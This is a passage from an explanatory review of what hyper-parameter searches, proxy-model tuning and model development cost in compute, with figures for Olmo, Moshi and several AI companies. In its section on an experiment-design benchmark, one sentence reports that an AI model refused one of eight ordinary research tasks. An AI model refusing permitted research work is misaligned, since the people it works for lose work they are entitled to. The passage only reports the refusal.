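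Researchers seldom reported the size of their hyper-parameter searches. In a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials. For a well-known question-answering model, Dodge and colleagues estimated that a random search would need about 55 trials, or 18 GPU-days, to match the published score. The original paper did not describe its search, and the model's developers may have needed fewer trials, since experience can guide a manual search.

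### Untuned baselines

Researchers usually tune a new method carefully and compare it with an older one, the baseline. If they tune the baseline less, the new method looks better than it is. Suppose the two are equally good and the scores of random configurations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points, as in a simulation from the 2021 paper. The best of 30 trials of the new method would beat a single trial of the baseline by 14 points on average. Real gaps are usually smaller, because researchers tend to take the baseline's settings from an earlier paper instead of drawing them at random.

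Comparisons between methods with unequal budgets can still be useful. Dodge and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a method that wins with the smaller budget would still win with a larger one. The result is ambiguous only when the method with the larger budget wins.

Many papers had claimed that new optimisers for pre-training reach the same loss as AdamW with half the tokens, a twofold speed-up. Several of those papers took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that, for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A poorly tuned baseline could therefore account for all of a claimed twofold gain.

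They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser, so using the same settings for both would have put one at a disadvantage. After tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast and no longer scored higher on benchmarks.

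Researchers disagree about whether the speed advantage of new optimisers over AdamW shrinks as models grow, and the disagreement is about tuning. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Muon, one of the fastest new optimisers, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This required adjusting the learning rate and weight decay correctly as the model grew, and the advantage quickly disappeared when the adjustment was wrong.

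Wen and colleagues predicted Muon's settings at 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models rather than searching them fully. The full search they report as a check at that size was for AdamW, so Muon may have been slightly out of tune in their largest comparison. According to both papers, a speed-up of 1.4 times is realistic for small models, and poor tuning can create or hide a difference of that size.

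Comparisons of speed are this sensitive because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, then a small change in loss corresponds to a change in compute of

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C}\approx-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of the scaling exponent α as low as 0.05, at which a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can easily raise the loss by 2%, which would look like a major difference between optimisers in a comparison.

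Comparing optimisers fairly takes many training runs. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser in up to 12 combinations of model size and data, with many trials in each. A researcher with a new optimiser and a small budget may be able to tune that optimiser but not ten rivals, which probably explains many weak baselines better than any intent to mislead.

### The searches behind one research project

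Strubell and colleagues published the best early record of a complete project, the development of their own sentence-analysis model. The project ran 4,789 jobs in 123 small grid searches, an average of 39 jobs per search. The shortest job lasted three minutes, which indicates a crash, and the longest lasted nine days.

| | Jobs | GPU-hours | Cloud price | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model once | 1 | 120 | $52–$175 | $5 |
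| Tuning it for a new dataset | 24 | 2,880 | $1,238–$4,205 | $118 |
| The whole project | 4,789 | 239,942 | $103,000–$350,000 | $9,870 |

The project kept about 60 GPUs busy for almost six months. Tuning the finished model for a new dataset would take only 1.2% of that GPU time, so most of the cost came from repeating the search as the design changed. Someone who only wants to use the model pays the tuning cost in the second row, not the full development cost in the third.

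The same paper gives a much larger and more famous figure for Google's automated search for a better network design, which produced the Evolved Transformer. The search tried about 15,000 designs and, much like successive halving, dropped over 13,000 of them at the first evaluation, which cut the total training steps from 3.6 billion to 979 million. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search would have cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million on rented GPUs and emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

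This estimate was 18.7 times too high. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, co-written by the designers of the search, Google's smaller model took 2.3 times less computation per step, and its batches were an eighth the size. Dividing the GPU price by 18.7 gives $51,000 to $172,000. Google's more efficient chips and data centre reduced the emissions further, to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate.

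Strubell and colleagues' estimate for Google's own chips attracted less attention but was much closer. They calculated 32,623 TPU-hours, and the later paper reports 32,633. But they priced these hours at $44,000 to $147,000, using the hourly rate for a four-chip device, as they had for BERT. Since the later paper counts single chips, the price should have been about $11,000 to $37,000.

Developers run such a search once for a type of problem and can then use the resulting design in many models. The press often misreported the original estimate as the emissions from training one model. Google used the Evolved Transformer in its chatbot Meena and estimated that the more efficient design avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions in that one training run, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

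## Tuning on small models before the large run

A random search of 59 full-size trials would cost $115 million for Olmo 3 32B. Developers avoid most of this cost by searching with a proxy model, a small version of the model they plan to build, and transferring the best settings to the large one. This works only if they know how the best settings change with model size.

### What a proxy saves

Under the 6ND rule, dividing both N and D by 10 cuts the cost of a trial to 1% of the final run, so 100 trials cost as much as the final run itself. Dividing both by 30 brings 100 trials down to about 11% of it. For Olmo 3 32B, at $1.95 million per run, the prices would be:

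| Cut in N and D | Parameters | Tokens | One trial | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | $1.95 million | $195 million |
| Tenfold | 3.2 billion | 550 billion | $19,500 | $1.95 million |
| Thirtyfold | 1.1 billion | 183 billion | $2,200 | $217,000 |

Shortening the run matters as much as shrinking the model. If each trial trained a model a tenth of the size on all 5.5 trillion tokens, 100 trials would take as much compute as ten final runs.

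Chip time usually falls by less than these figures suggest. Chips running narrow models spend time waiting for data from memory, and attention and the output layer take a larger share of these models' FLOPs. However, a small enough model fits on one chip, which lets many trials run in parallel without communication between chips.

### Scaling settings with width

When a network is set up in the usual way, the best learning rate changes with its width. Yang, Hu and colleagues, in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), trained small image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten. The narrowest network's best rate performed very badly on the widest one.

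The reason lies in how sums grow. A unit in a hidden layer of width n adds up n products of a weight and an input:

$$h=\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j x_j$$

At the start of training, the weights are random and unrelated to the inputs. Positive and negative products largely cancel, so the sum grows only as √n, and giving the weights a variance proportional to 1/n keeps its size constant. Updates do not cancel in this way. The Adam optimiser (AdamW without the weight decay) moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, in a direction that depends on the input that weight multiplies. The changes therefore tend to push the sum the same way:

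$$\Delta h\approx\sum_{j=1}^{n}\eta\,|x_j|\ \propto\ n\,\eta$$

To keep this change the same at every width, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

Lowering the learning rate of the whole model would create a new problem. A token's embedding is a single row of a table, so a change to it does not add up over n weights. With a rate proportional to 1/n, the embeddings of a wide model would hardly learn at all. Maximal update parametrisation, often written μP, therefore gives each part of the network its own rule. When the width grows by a factor r, the rules for Adam are:

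| Part of the network | Variance of starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and biases | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden matrices | divided by r | divided by r |
| Output layer | divided by r² | divided by r |

μP also changes the scaling of attention scores. Each score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, both with d entries. Transformers usually divide it by √d, but μP divides it by d because the two vectors become correlated during training, which makes their dot product grow in proportion to d.

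For example, if the best learning rate for the hidden matrices is 0.006 at a width of 256, the rules give 0.000375 at a width of 4,096. A developer can search at the small width, apply the table once, and train the large model without searching again.

### Tests on GPT-3 and BERT

Yang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Their proxy had the same depth but a width of 256, which left it with 40 million parameters. They ran 350 random trials on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion, compared with 300 billion tokens for the target. As a share of the target run, the search took

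$$\frac{(40\times10^{6})\times(350\times4\times10^{9}+117\times16\times10^{9})}{(6.7\times10^{9})\times(300\times10^{9})}\approx 6.5\%$$

which they round to 7%. This count uses parameters alone. With GPT-3's sequences of 2,048 tokens and vocabulary of about 50,000, adding the attention comparisons and the output layer would raise it to between 9% and 11%. It is still a small price for 467 trials.

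The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests. But tuning may not explain the whole gain, because the comparison run mistakenly used an older way of encoding word positions, and the tuned model trained with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

The saving was smaller for BERT. The researchers tried 256 configurations on a 13-million-parameter proxy, training each for a tenth of the usual number of steps. The whole search cost about as much as one full BERT-large run. The settings from this one search raised accuracy on MNLI, the sentence-pair test, from 86.3 to 87.0 for BERT-large and from 84.2 to 84.3 for BERT-Base. Copying the proxy's settings without the rescaling made training diverge at both sizes.

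A fairer test gives both approaches the same amount of compute. On a translation task, the FLOPs used for five trials of a 40-million-parameter model were enough for 64 trials of a proxy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.0 for direct tuning and 35.3 for the proxy. The gap was larger at the lower quartile, where direct tuning scored 33.6 and the proxy 35.3. With equal numbers of trials, direct tuning did slightly better, so the proxy's advantage comes from running more trials with the same compute.

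### Predicting the loss as well

A proxy can show which learning rate to use without showing how good the large model will be. *nanoLM* describes a way to estimate that too. Its developers searched for settings at a width of 256, mainly the learning rate, and used μP to carry them to a series of wider models. They then fitted the losses of those models to the curve

$$L=aN^{b}+c$$

and read off the prediction for a width of 8,192.

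| | 26 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the largest proxy | 3.45 | 2.958 |
| Predicted loss of the target | 3.381 | 2.861 |
| Actual loss of the target | 3.41 | 2.883 |
| Published cost, as a share of the target run | 13.1% | 14.2% |

The largest proxies already had losses close to the actual ones, so predicting those losses to within 1% is less impressive than it sounds. For the 26-billion-parameter model, the curve predicted a loss 0.07 lower than the largest proxy's, but the actual loss was 0.04 lower. An error of 0.03 could easily hide the difference between two competing designs.

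Most of the 13.1% is compute used for the prediction. The published formula and model dimensions imply that the search for settings took only about 2% of the target model's FLOPs, while the wider proxies took the other 11%, including 7% for the largest. The 14.2% for the 52-billion-parameter model seems too low, because the same formula gives 14.4% for its wider proxies before any search is counted. Nine or ten search trials would bring the total to about 17%.

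The target runs were also short. The 52-billion-parameter model trained on 10.5 billion tokens, or 0.2 per parameter, while Olmo 3 32B trained on about 170 per parameter. The cost ratio would be the same in a full-length run, because the proxies train on as many tokens as the target, but it is unknown whether the predictions would be as accurate.

### Fitting formulas to many runs

Developers can also leave the network as it is and measure how the best settings move. *Predictable Scale* does this with its 3,700 models, and the result is known as the Step Law:

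$$\eta=1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}\qquad\qquad B=0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

Here η is the peak learning rate, B is the batch size in tokens, and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the formulas give a peak learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million tokens.

They also show that copying the settings of a proxy with a tenth of the N and D would give the large model too high a learning rate and too small a batch. The large model's best learning rate is 0.39 times the proxy's, and its best batch is 3.7 times as large.

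The researchers trained the billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with 120 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and left these runs out of the fit. The Step Law's choice came within 0.09% of the lowest loss, while three earlier formulas missed it by more than 0.9%. If loss falls with compute at the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a 0.9% difference in loss corresponds to nearly a fifth of the training compute, and a 0.09% difference to about 2%. The Step Law also worked reasonably well on mixture-of-experts models, coming within 0.5% of the lowest loss, and on text that was more than half code, coming within 0.25%.

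However, current models are far outside the range the study tested. For Olmo 3 32B, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, the Step Law gives a batch size of 11 million tokens, but the developers used about 8 million. For Beam, it gives 25 million, half of what its developers used. Developers also choose batch sizes to keep their chips busy, so these differences do not prove the Step Law wrong.

The formulas also depend on the learning-rate schedule. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) points out that every run used to fit the Step Law had a warm-up of 2,000 steps and ended at a learning rate of 0.00001, so the law predicts only the peak rate. *Predictable Scale* reports that the best peak was lower when the rate fell to a tenth of its peak instead.

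*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) instead fits one formula for the loss, with model size, number of updates and batch size as separate inputs. The formula recovers how the best batch size grows with data and also estimates the loss at other batch sizes, which would help a developer whose hardware rules out the best one.

### Depth, batch size and training length

μP's theory covers only width. Yang and colleagues found in small experiments that many settings also carried over to deeper models, larger batches and longer runs, but that dropout and weight decay did not transfer well. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a larger test by Lingle that confirmed the method but found it sensitive to details of the architecture.

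Dey, Zhang and colleagues, in *Don't be lazy* (2025), found that the best settings change with depth, both in the usual set-up and under μP. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model adds up more terms. Their method, CompleteP, divides each layer's output by a factor proportional to the number of layers. With this change, the best settings stayed stable from 2 layers to 128.

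Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, extended CompleteP to batch size, weight decay and training length. They also got good transfer when dividing by the square root of the depth, which had failed for Dey and colleagues. That earlier attempt may have failed because the published code used the same ε, a small constant in AdamW, for all weights, contrary to the paper's advice.

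Their rule for the other two dimensions is short. If the batch grows by a factor m_B and the number of tokens by m_D, then

$$\eta'=\eta\sqrt{\frac{m_B}{m_D}}\qquad\qquad \lambda'=\lambda\sqrt{\frac{m_B}{m_D}}$$

where λ is the weight decay. Each update shrinks the weights by ηλ, which changes by m_B/m_D, while the number of updates changes by m_D/m_B. The total shrinkage over the run therefore stays the same. Four times as many tokens with the same batch size, for example, call for half the learning rate and half the weight decay.

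This rule conflicts with the Step Law. If the token count D grows tenfold and the batch size grows as D^0.571, as the Step Law recommends, this rule lowers the learning rate to 0.61 times its old value, while the Step Law doubles it. One difference is that the Step Law's runs kept weight decay fixed at 0.1. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) reports a similar conflict between its theory and some published fits. It notes that the fits also disagree with each other, since DeepSeek found that the best learning rate falls as the token budget grows. Changes in model size, it adds, make such fits hard to compare.

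A developer who shortens the proxy's run therefore cannot even be sure whether to raise or lower the learning rate. The consequences may be mild, since *Predictable Scale* found that small errors around the best values hardly matter. But errors may not be small when the number of tokens changes thirtyfold or a hundredfold, so checking the trend at a few intermediate sizes seems worthwhile.

The best shape for the learning-rate schedule also changes with the length of the run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested 4,842 ways of lowering the learning rate over a run, and the best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one.

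Small models make much larger searches possible because each trial takes little compute. The same researchers tuned separate settings for 13 types of network component, with further adjustments by depth, on a model of 50 million parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens. A model with one shared set of tuned values needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. They then used the settings, without a new search, on a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, which took about 420 times the compute. The advantage shrank to about 1.3 times. They do not know whether the transfer was imperfect or whether such detailed tuning matters less in large models.

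### Choosing data with small models

Developers also use small models to choose training data, but no scaling rule covers that choice. The best data mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 data mixtures at 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, with three seeds each and 100 tokens per parameter. They then compared all pairs of mixtures to see how often the one with the higher average score on ten question-answering tests in small models also scored higher in the billion-parameter models.

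When two mixtures were compared using models with 150 million parameters, the better one was also better at a billion parameters about 80% of the time. Each small run uses about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run, so testing all 25 mixtures takes a little over half the compute of one large run. But at 80% accuracy, the small runs would still give the wrong result for about 60 of the 300 possible pairs.

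Some of the mistakes are probably noise. Even at a billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some mixtures. Other mistakes arise because one mixture improves faster with model size and overtakes another. Magnusson and colleagues frequently saw trends cross in this way. Fitting a trend through several sizes should in principle catch these cases, but none of the eight trend-fitting methods they tried led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the mixtures at one size.

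Changing how small models are scored helped more. Small models fail most programming problems, so their scores hardly differ between data mixtures. When the researchers instead measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, the accuracy of their choices between mixtures rose from almost chance to about 80% on two programming tests. The change did not help with mathematics.

Scaling up from 150 million parameters to a billion is also a much easier test than developers face in practice. The table at the start of this section assumes a step from 1.1 or 3.2 billion parameters to 32 billion, and the study cannot show how accurate the choices would be for a step that large.

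Its experiments, which trained 1,050 models, took about 820,000 H100 hours, more than four-fifths of what Olmo 3 32B's pre-training took. The largest models needed about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs each. Even if all the models had been that large, the chips would have averaged 25% of their peak speed, and most were far smaller. Unless other work accounts for many of the hours, small proxy runs can take several times as much chip time as their FLOPs suggest.

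### Problems that small models do not show

A large run can fail with settings that worked well in the proxy. When Yang and colleagues first trained their 6.7-billion-parameter model with the tuned settings, it diverged repeatedly. They traced the problem to numbers in the backward pass that were too small for the 16-bit format, and switched to 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory. They suspect the search had picked more aggressive settings than the original GPT-3 used, such as a higher learning rate for some weights. The 7% figure for the search includes neither the failed attempts nor the slower arithmetic.

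The same risk exists at a smaller scale. In the seed study by van der Wal and colleagues, both failed runs were at the largest size, so a search using only the smaller sizes would not have revealed any failures.

Reinforcement learning settings are even harder to tune on a small model. The studies of μP, CompleteP and the Step Law all trained on fixed data, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data. A small model may fail every attempt at a hard problem, which leaves it with no gradient, so the trial can't be used to choose a learning rate. Using easier problems would fix this, but the best settings for them may differ from those for hard problems.

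Khatri and colleagues compared recipes in shorter runs instead of on smaller models, but a single comparison could still use 16% as much compute as their largest run. Short runs can also be misleading. A short run would have made longer answers look worse, although they eventually raised the model's score.

### Choosing better experiments

A search also costs less when the researcher designing it learns more from each trial and so needs fewer trials. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in 20 AI models and 24 human experts on eight research tasks, such as selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning models.

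In each attempt, the person or model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI agent wrote the code for everyone and ran it on one H100 for up to 40 GPU-hours. At least two experts tried each task, and models were compared with the best human attempt. If that expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as compute-efficient.

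Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the best human attempts. On average, it would need about 17 GPU-hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. The size of its lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly due to large differences in results between tasks, and because Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks and completed only seven.

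A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, mostly in salary. The experiments' forty GPU-hours cost $100 at the study's price of $2.50 an hour, so running the AI models cost more than the experiments they helped to plan. The expense of running the models would matter much less for experiments on hundreds of chips.

The advantage may not carry over to such experiments. The test measured time on a single chip, running one experiment at a time, so each result could guide the next experiment. Developers with a large cluster run many trials at once and have fewer chances to learn between them. The tasks also had a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. With so few tasks, the drop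 was not statistically significant, and the human experts had worked with the score available.

The AI models mostly won by combining and adjusting known techniques. Among 540 of their final submissions, none contained a component new to the literature. They were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

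## How much of the compute goes to the final run

Even with cheap proxy models, developers run so many trials that the preparation often takes several times as much chip time as the run it prepares for. Published figures for this effort use three different totals:

- The final run is the run, or chain of runs, that produces the released model. For Olmo 3, the chain goes from pre-training to reinforcement learning.
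- A model's development total adds the searches, failed runs, debugging and ablations (runs that change or remove one ingredient to see whether it matters).
- A company's research compute covers everything it computes for research over a period, including synthetic data, basic research and models it never releases.

Dividing either of the larger totals by the final run gives a multiplier, which is the inverse of the final run's share f:

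$$M=\frac{\text{total}}{\text{final run}}=\frac{1}{f}$$

If M is the ratio of total compute to the final run's compute, then at M = 5 each hour of compute in the final run comes with four hours of other compute. Percentages are easier to misread than M. At M = 1.5, development uses 50% as much compute as the final run but 33% of the total, and at least one paper has confused the two.

A breakdown by Epoch AI puts research compute at 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, and at 45% and 59% for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai in parts of that year. The rest went mainly to staff and to running models for customers. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it relies on press reports, while the other two come from stock-market filings.

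### Two generations of Olmo

The Allen Institute for AI has twice measured the resources used to develop its models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) covered its earlier models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They logged the power of one server throughout each run and scaled it up to all the servers in use. The final runs took 913 MWh and the 813 development runs took 459 MWh, so the total was 1.5 times the energy used by the final runs. Development took 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%, so total GPU-hours were 1.7 times those of the final runs.

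Even here, the line between final runs and development is a matter of choice. The list of final runs includes six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting their 84 MWh as development raises the energy multiplier from 1.5 to about 1.7.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* breaks down the GPU-hours for Olmo 3 by stage. Mid-training, which here includes training on longer texts, continues pre-training on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset.

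| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 97.5% | 40 |
| Learning from worked examples | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Learning from pairs of answers | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% | 14 |
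| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% | 11 |
| All stages | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 82.2% | 5.6 |

At $2 an hour, the final runs would cost about $3 million and the whole project about $17 million, excluding synthetic data. The whole project used 5.3 times as much energy as the final runs, or 6.3 times as much if synthetic data is included.

The multiplier tends to be low where a single run takes many hours of compute. The hours spent on developing pre-training would have been enough for only 2.7 more pre-training runs of the 32-billion-parameter model, while those spent on developing mid-training would have covered about 500 repeats of the 7-billion-parameter model's main mid-training run. A high multiplier adds little to the total if the runs are short. Learning from pairs of answers has a multiplier of 35 but took less than 1% of all the hours.

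Which runs count as final can also be unclear. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers trained on worked examples twice, at two learning rates, and then merged the results. Both runs count as final because both contributed to the released model. If the developers had kept only the better one, the other would have been a hyper-parameter trial.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* puts development at 82.2% of total compute, compared with "~50%" for the earlier models. But Morrison and colleagues had found that development was half of final training, not half of the total. Its share of the total was a third by energy and 41% by GPU-hours. The increase is therefore larger than the newer paper suggests. In GPU-hours, development's share doubled, and the ratio of total compute to final training rose from 1.7 to 5.6.

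The paper attributes the increase to the additional stages of training, each of which needs its own experiments. Its figures give this limited support. Leaving out all the post-training stages lowers the development share only from 82.2% to 79.5%. Mid-training was not entirely new either, since the development runs for the earlier models had already tested recipes for it. Most of the increase seems to come from much heavier experimentation on the base model. Mid-training experiments alone used 3.6 times as many GPU-hours as all the development in the earlier study.

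### Moshi

Moshi is a 7-billion-parameter model that holds spoken conversations in real time. Kyutai, a French research lab, developed it over nine months and gave outside researchers its training logs. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, sorted 3,534 runs by purpose. They had only overall figures for the text model from which Moshi started. The whole project used about 3 million GPU-hours:

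| Purpose | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Design and hyper-parameter tuning | 71% |
| Debugging and failed runs | almost 14% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Final training | under 4% |

The multiplier is therefore more than 25, or about 23 without the ablations and safety analyses. Kyutai ran most of the ablations after it had finished the model, partly for the scientific paper, so it is debatable whether they belong in the total.

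The number of runs is a poor measure of the compute they used. Kyutai discarded 1,472 runs as failures, 42% of those logged, but it stopped most of them quickly, so they used only about 10% of the compute. The 80 ablation runs used slightly more, so an average ablation took about 20 times as much compute as an average failure. Nineteen runs used more than three GPU-years each, and together they accounted for 30% of the compute.

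During the logged runs, checking progress on held-out data and evaluating the model's outputs took 10% of the compute. About a quarter of the evaluation compute went into generating samples for people to judge.

The multiplier differed enormously between parts of the project:

| Part | Share taken by the final run | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Speech model, pre-training | 3.9% | 26 |
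| Speech model, post-training | 0.9% | 110 |
| Speech model, fine-tuning | 2.0% | 50 |
| Data generator, post-training | 10.6% | 9 |
| Data generator, fine-tuning | 8.2% | 12 |
| Audio tokeniser, which converts sound to tokens and back | 0.9% | 110 |

For the speech model as a whole, including early experiments with other designs, the multiplier was about 40. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the gap between 6.5 and 40 mainly to novelty. Kyutai built the text model with a well-known recipe, but few people had tried to build anything like the speech model. Speech also had no established scaling rules, so more of the experiments had to be large.

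The data generator, which turned written conversations into speech for training, also supports this explanation. It was a variant of the speech model that Kyutai had already designed, and its multipliers were around 10, compared with 50 to 110 for the same two stages of the original model. The same team trained both models on the same kind of machine.

Novelty is probably only part of the reason Moshi's multiplier is higher than Olmo's. López-Rauhut and colleagues point out that Kyutai was a new lab, so nearly everything it had to learn appears in the logs. An established lab starts with knowledge from earlier projects, whose compute it may not count. The Allen Institute's *DataDecide* experiments, for example, took about 820,000 GPU-hours. If the Olmo 3 total does not include them, adding them would raise its multiplier from 5.6 to 6.2.

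### Estimates for whole companies

Few companies publish logs like Kyutai's, so Denain and Wu combined financial data with estimates of what the final runs cost. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For OpenAI, the researchers used an earlier estimate from Epoch AI.

| Company | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs | Multiplier |
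|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

Denain and Wu converted the estimated training FLOPs of each model from the two Chinese companies into dollars, using an assumed utilisation and rental price. They matched each period's spending with the models released a quarter later, because a company pays for a model's training some months before releasing it.

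The main uncertainties are utilisation, estimated at 15 to 35% for pre-training, and price, estimated at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The calculation was repeated 50,000 times with values drawn at random from distributions based on these ranges. Each draw applied the same utilisation and price to every model, on the grounds that both depend mostly on market conditions. This makes the error bars wider than separate draws for each model would, because the errors cannot cancel out between models.

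MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on the video generator Hailuo 02, whose training cost is uncertain, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

The spending figures may also not match the periods they are meant to cover. Epoch AI's breakdown of company expenses gives MiniMax's research compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu use $141 million for those months and the quarter before. If their figure is missing a quarter, the true share spent on final runs is lower, at about 17% if that quarter cost as much as the average of the other three. For Z.ai, the same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of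 its total for the half-year before. Spending may have grown more than fivefold in six months, but the periods may also not match. Z.ai's total also leaves out research on hardware it owns, and including that research would lower the share further.

Both the numerator and the denominator of the OpenAI estimate are uncertain. Press reports put the company's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion and reduce the share for final runs to 8%.

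Most of OpenAI's $480 million final-run cost comes from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of the three ranges gives about $390 million, or four-fifths of the total. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $130 million and the three highest $1.2 billion, although all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

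### From dollars to FLOPs

Denain and Wu stress that their shares measure spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because chips wait between jobs and more jobs fail. A dollar of experiments then buys fewer FLOPs than a dollar of final training. If all chips cost the same per hour and have the same peak speed, the two multipliers are related by

$$M_{\text{FLOP}}=1+\left(M_{\$}-1\right)\frac{U_{\text{other}}}{U_{\text{final}}}$$

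where U is utilisation. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, its multiplier of 10.4 in dollars would be only 5.7 in FLOPs. The final runs would then account for 17.5% of the FLOPs instead of 9.6%. The actual ratio of utilisations is unknown.

The same problem affects GPU-hours. Power draw is a poor guide to how much useful arithmetic a chip does. The chips that generated Olmo 3's rollouts drew nearly full power at around 0.5% of their peak speed. Olmo 3's development chips drew about 8% less energy per hour than those in the final runs, but this doesn't show that they were nearly as busy.

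### Which multipliers to compare

| Case | Total | Unit | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Olmo models | Model family | GPU-hours | 1.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Model family | GPU-hours | 5.6 |
| Moshi's text model | One part of a project | GPU-hours | 6.5 |
| Moshi's speech model | One part of a project | GPU-hours | about 40 |
| Moshi, all parts | Project | GPU-hours | over 25 |
| OpenAI | Company | Dollars | 10.4 |
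| MiniMax | Company | Dollars | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | Company | Dollars | 8.1 |

The parts of Moshi make the best comparison because the lab, chips and accounting were the same. Olmo 3 and Moshi's text model are also reasonably comparable, since both are language models and both figures count time mostly or entirely on H100s. Their multipliers are close, at 5.6 and 6.5. The two Olmo figures come from the same institute, but the earlier one covers several generations of models and less post-training.

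The company figures are only loosely comparable with one another because of their error bars. They are not directly comparable with the figures for single projects, because a company's total includes work on models that it has not yet released or never will. A company whose budget is growing quickly may also be paying already for experiments towards a much larger model, which lowers the share of its total that went to the models released so far.

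*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* cites the company estimates as support because its development share of 82.2% falls between their 77% and 90%. The two studies measure different totals in different units, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In both, however, final runs take a minority of the compute.

No single multiplier fits all of these figures. The multiplier of 20 that AI21 assumed in 2020 is too high for the standard language models in the table and too low for Moshi's speech model.

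### Do followers explore less?

If most of the compute goes into finding out what works, a company that learns this from others should be able to skip much of the search. Denain and Wu list several ways to learn it: reading publications, hearing rumours, studying how a leading model behaves and training on its outputs. Knowing that something is possible also helps. They reason that companies behind the frontier should put a larger share of their research compute into final runs.

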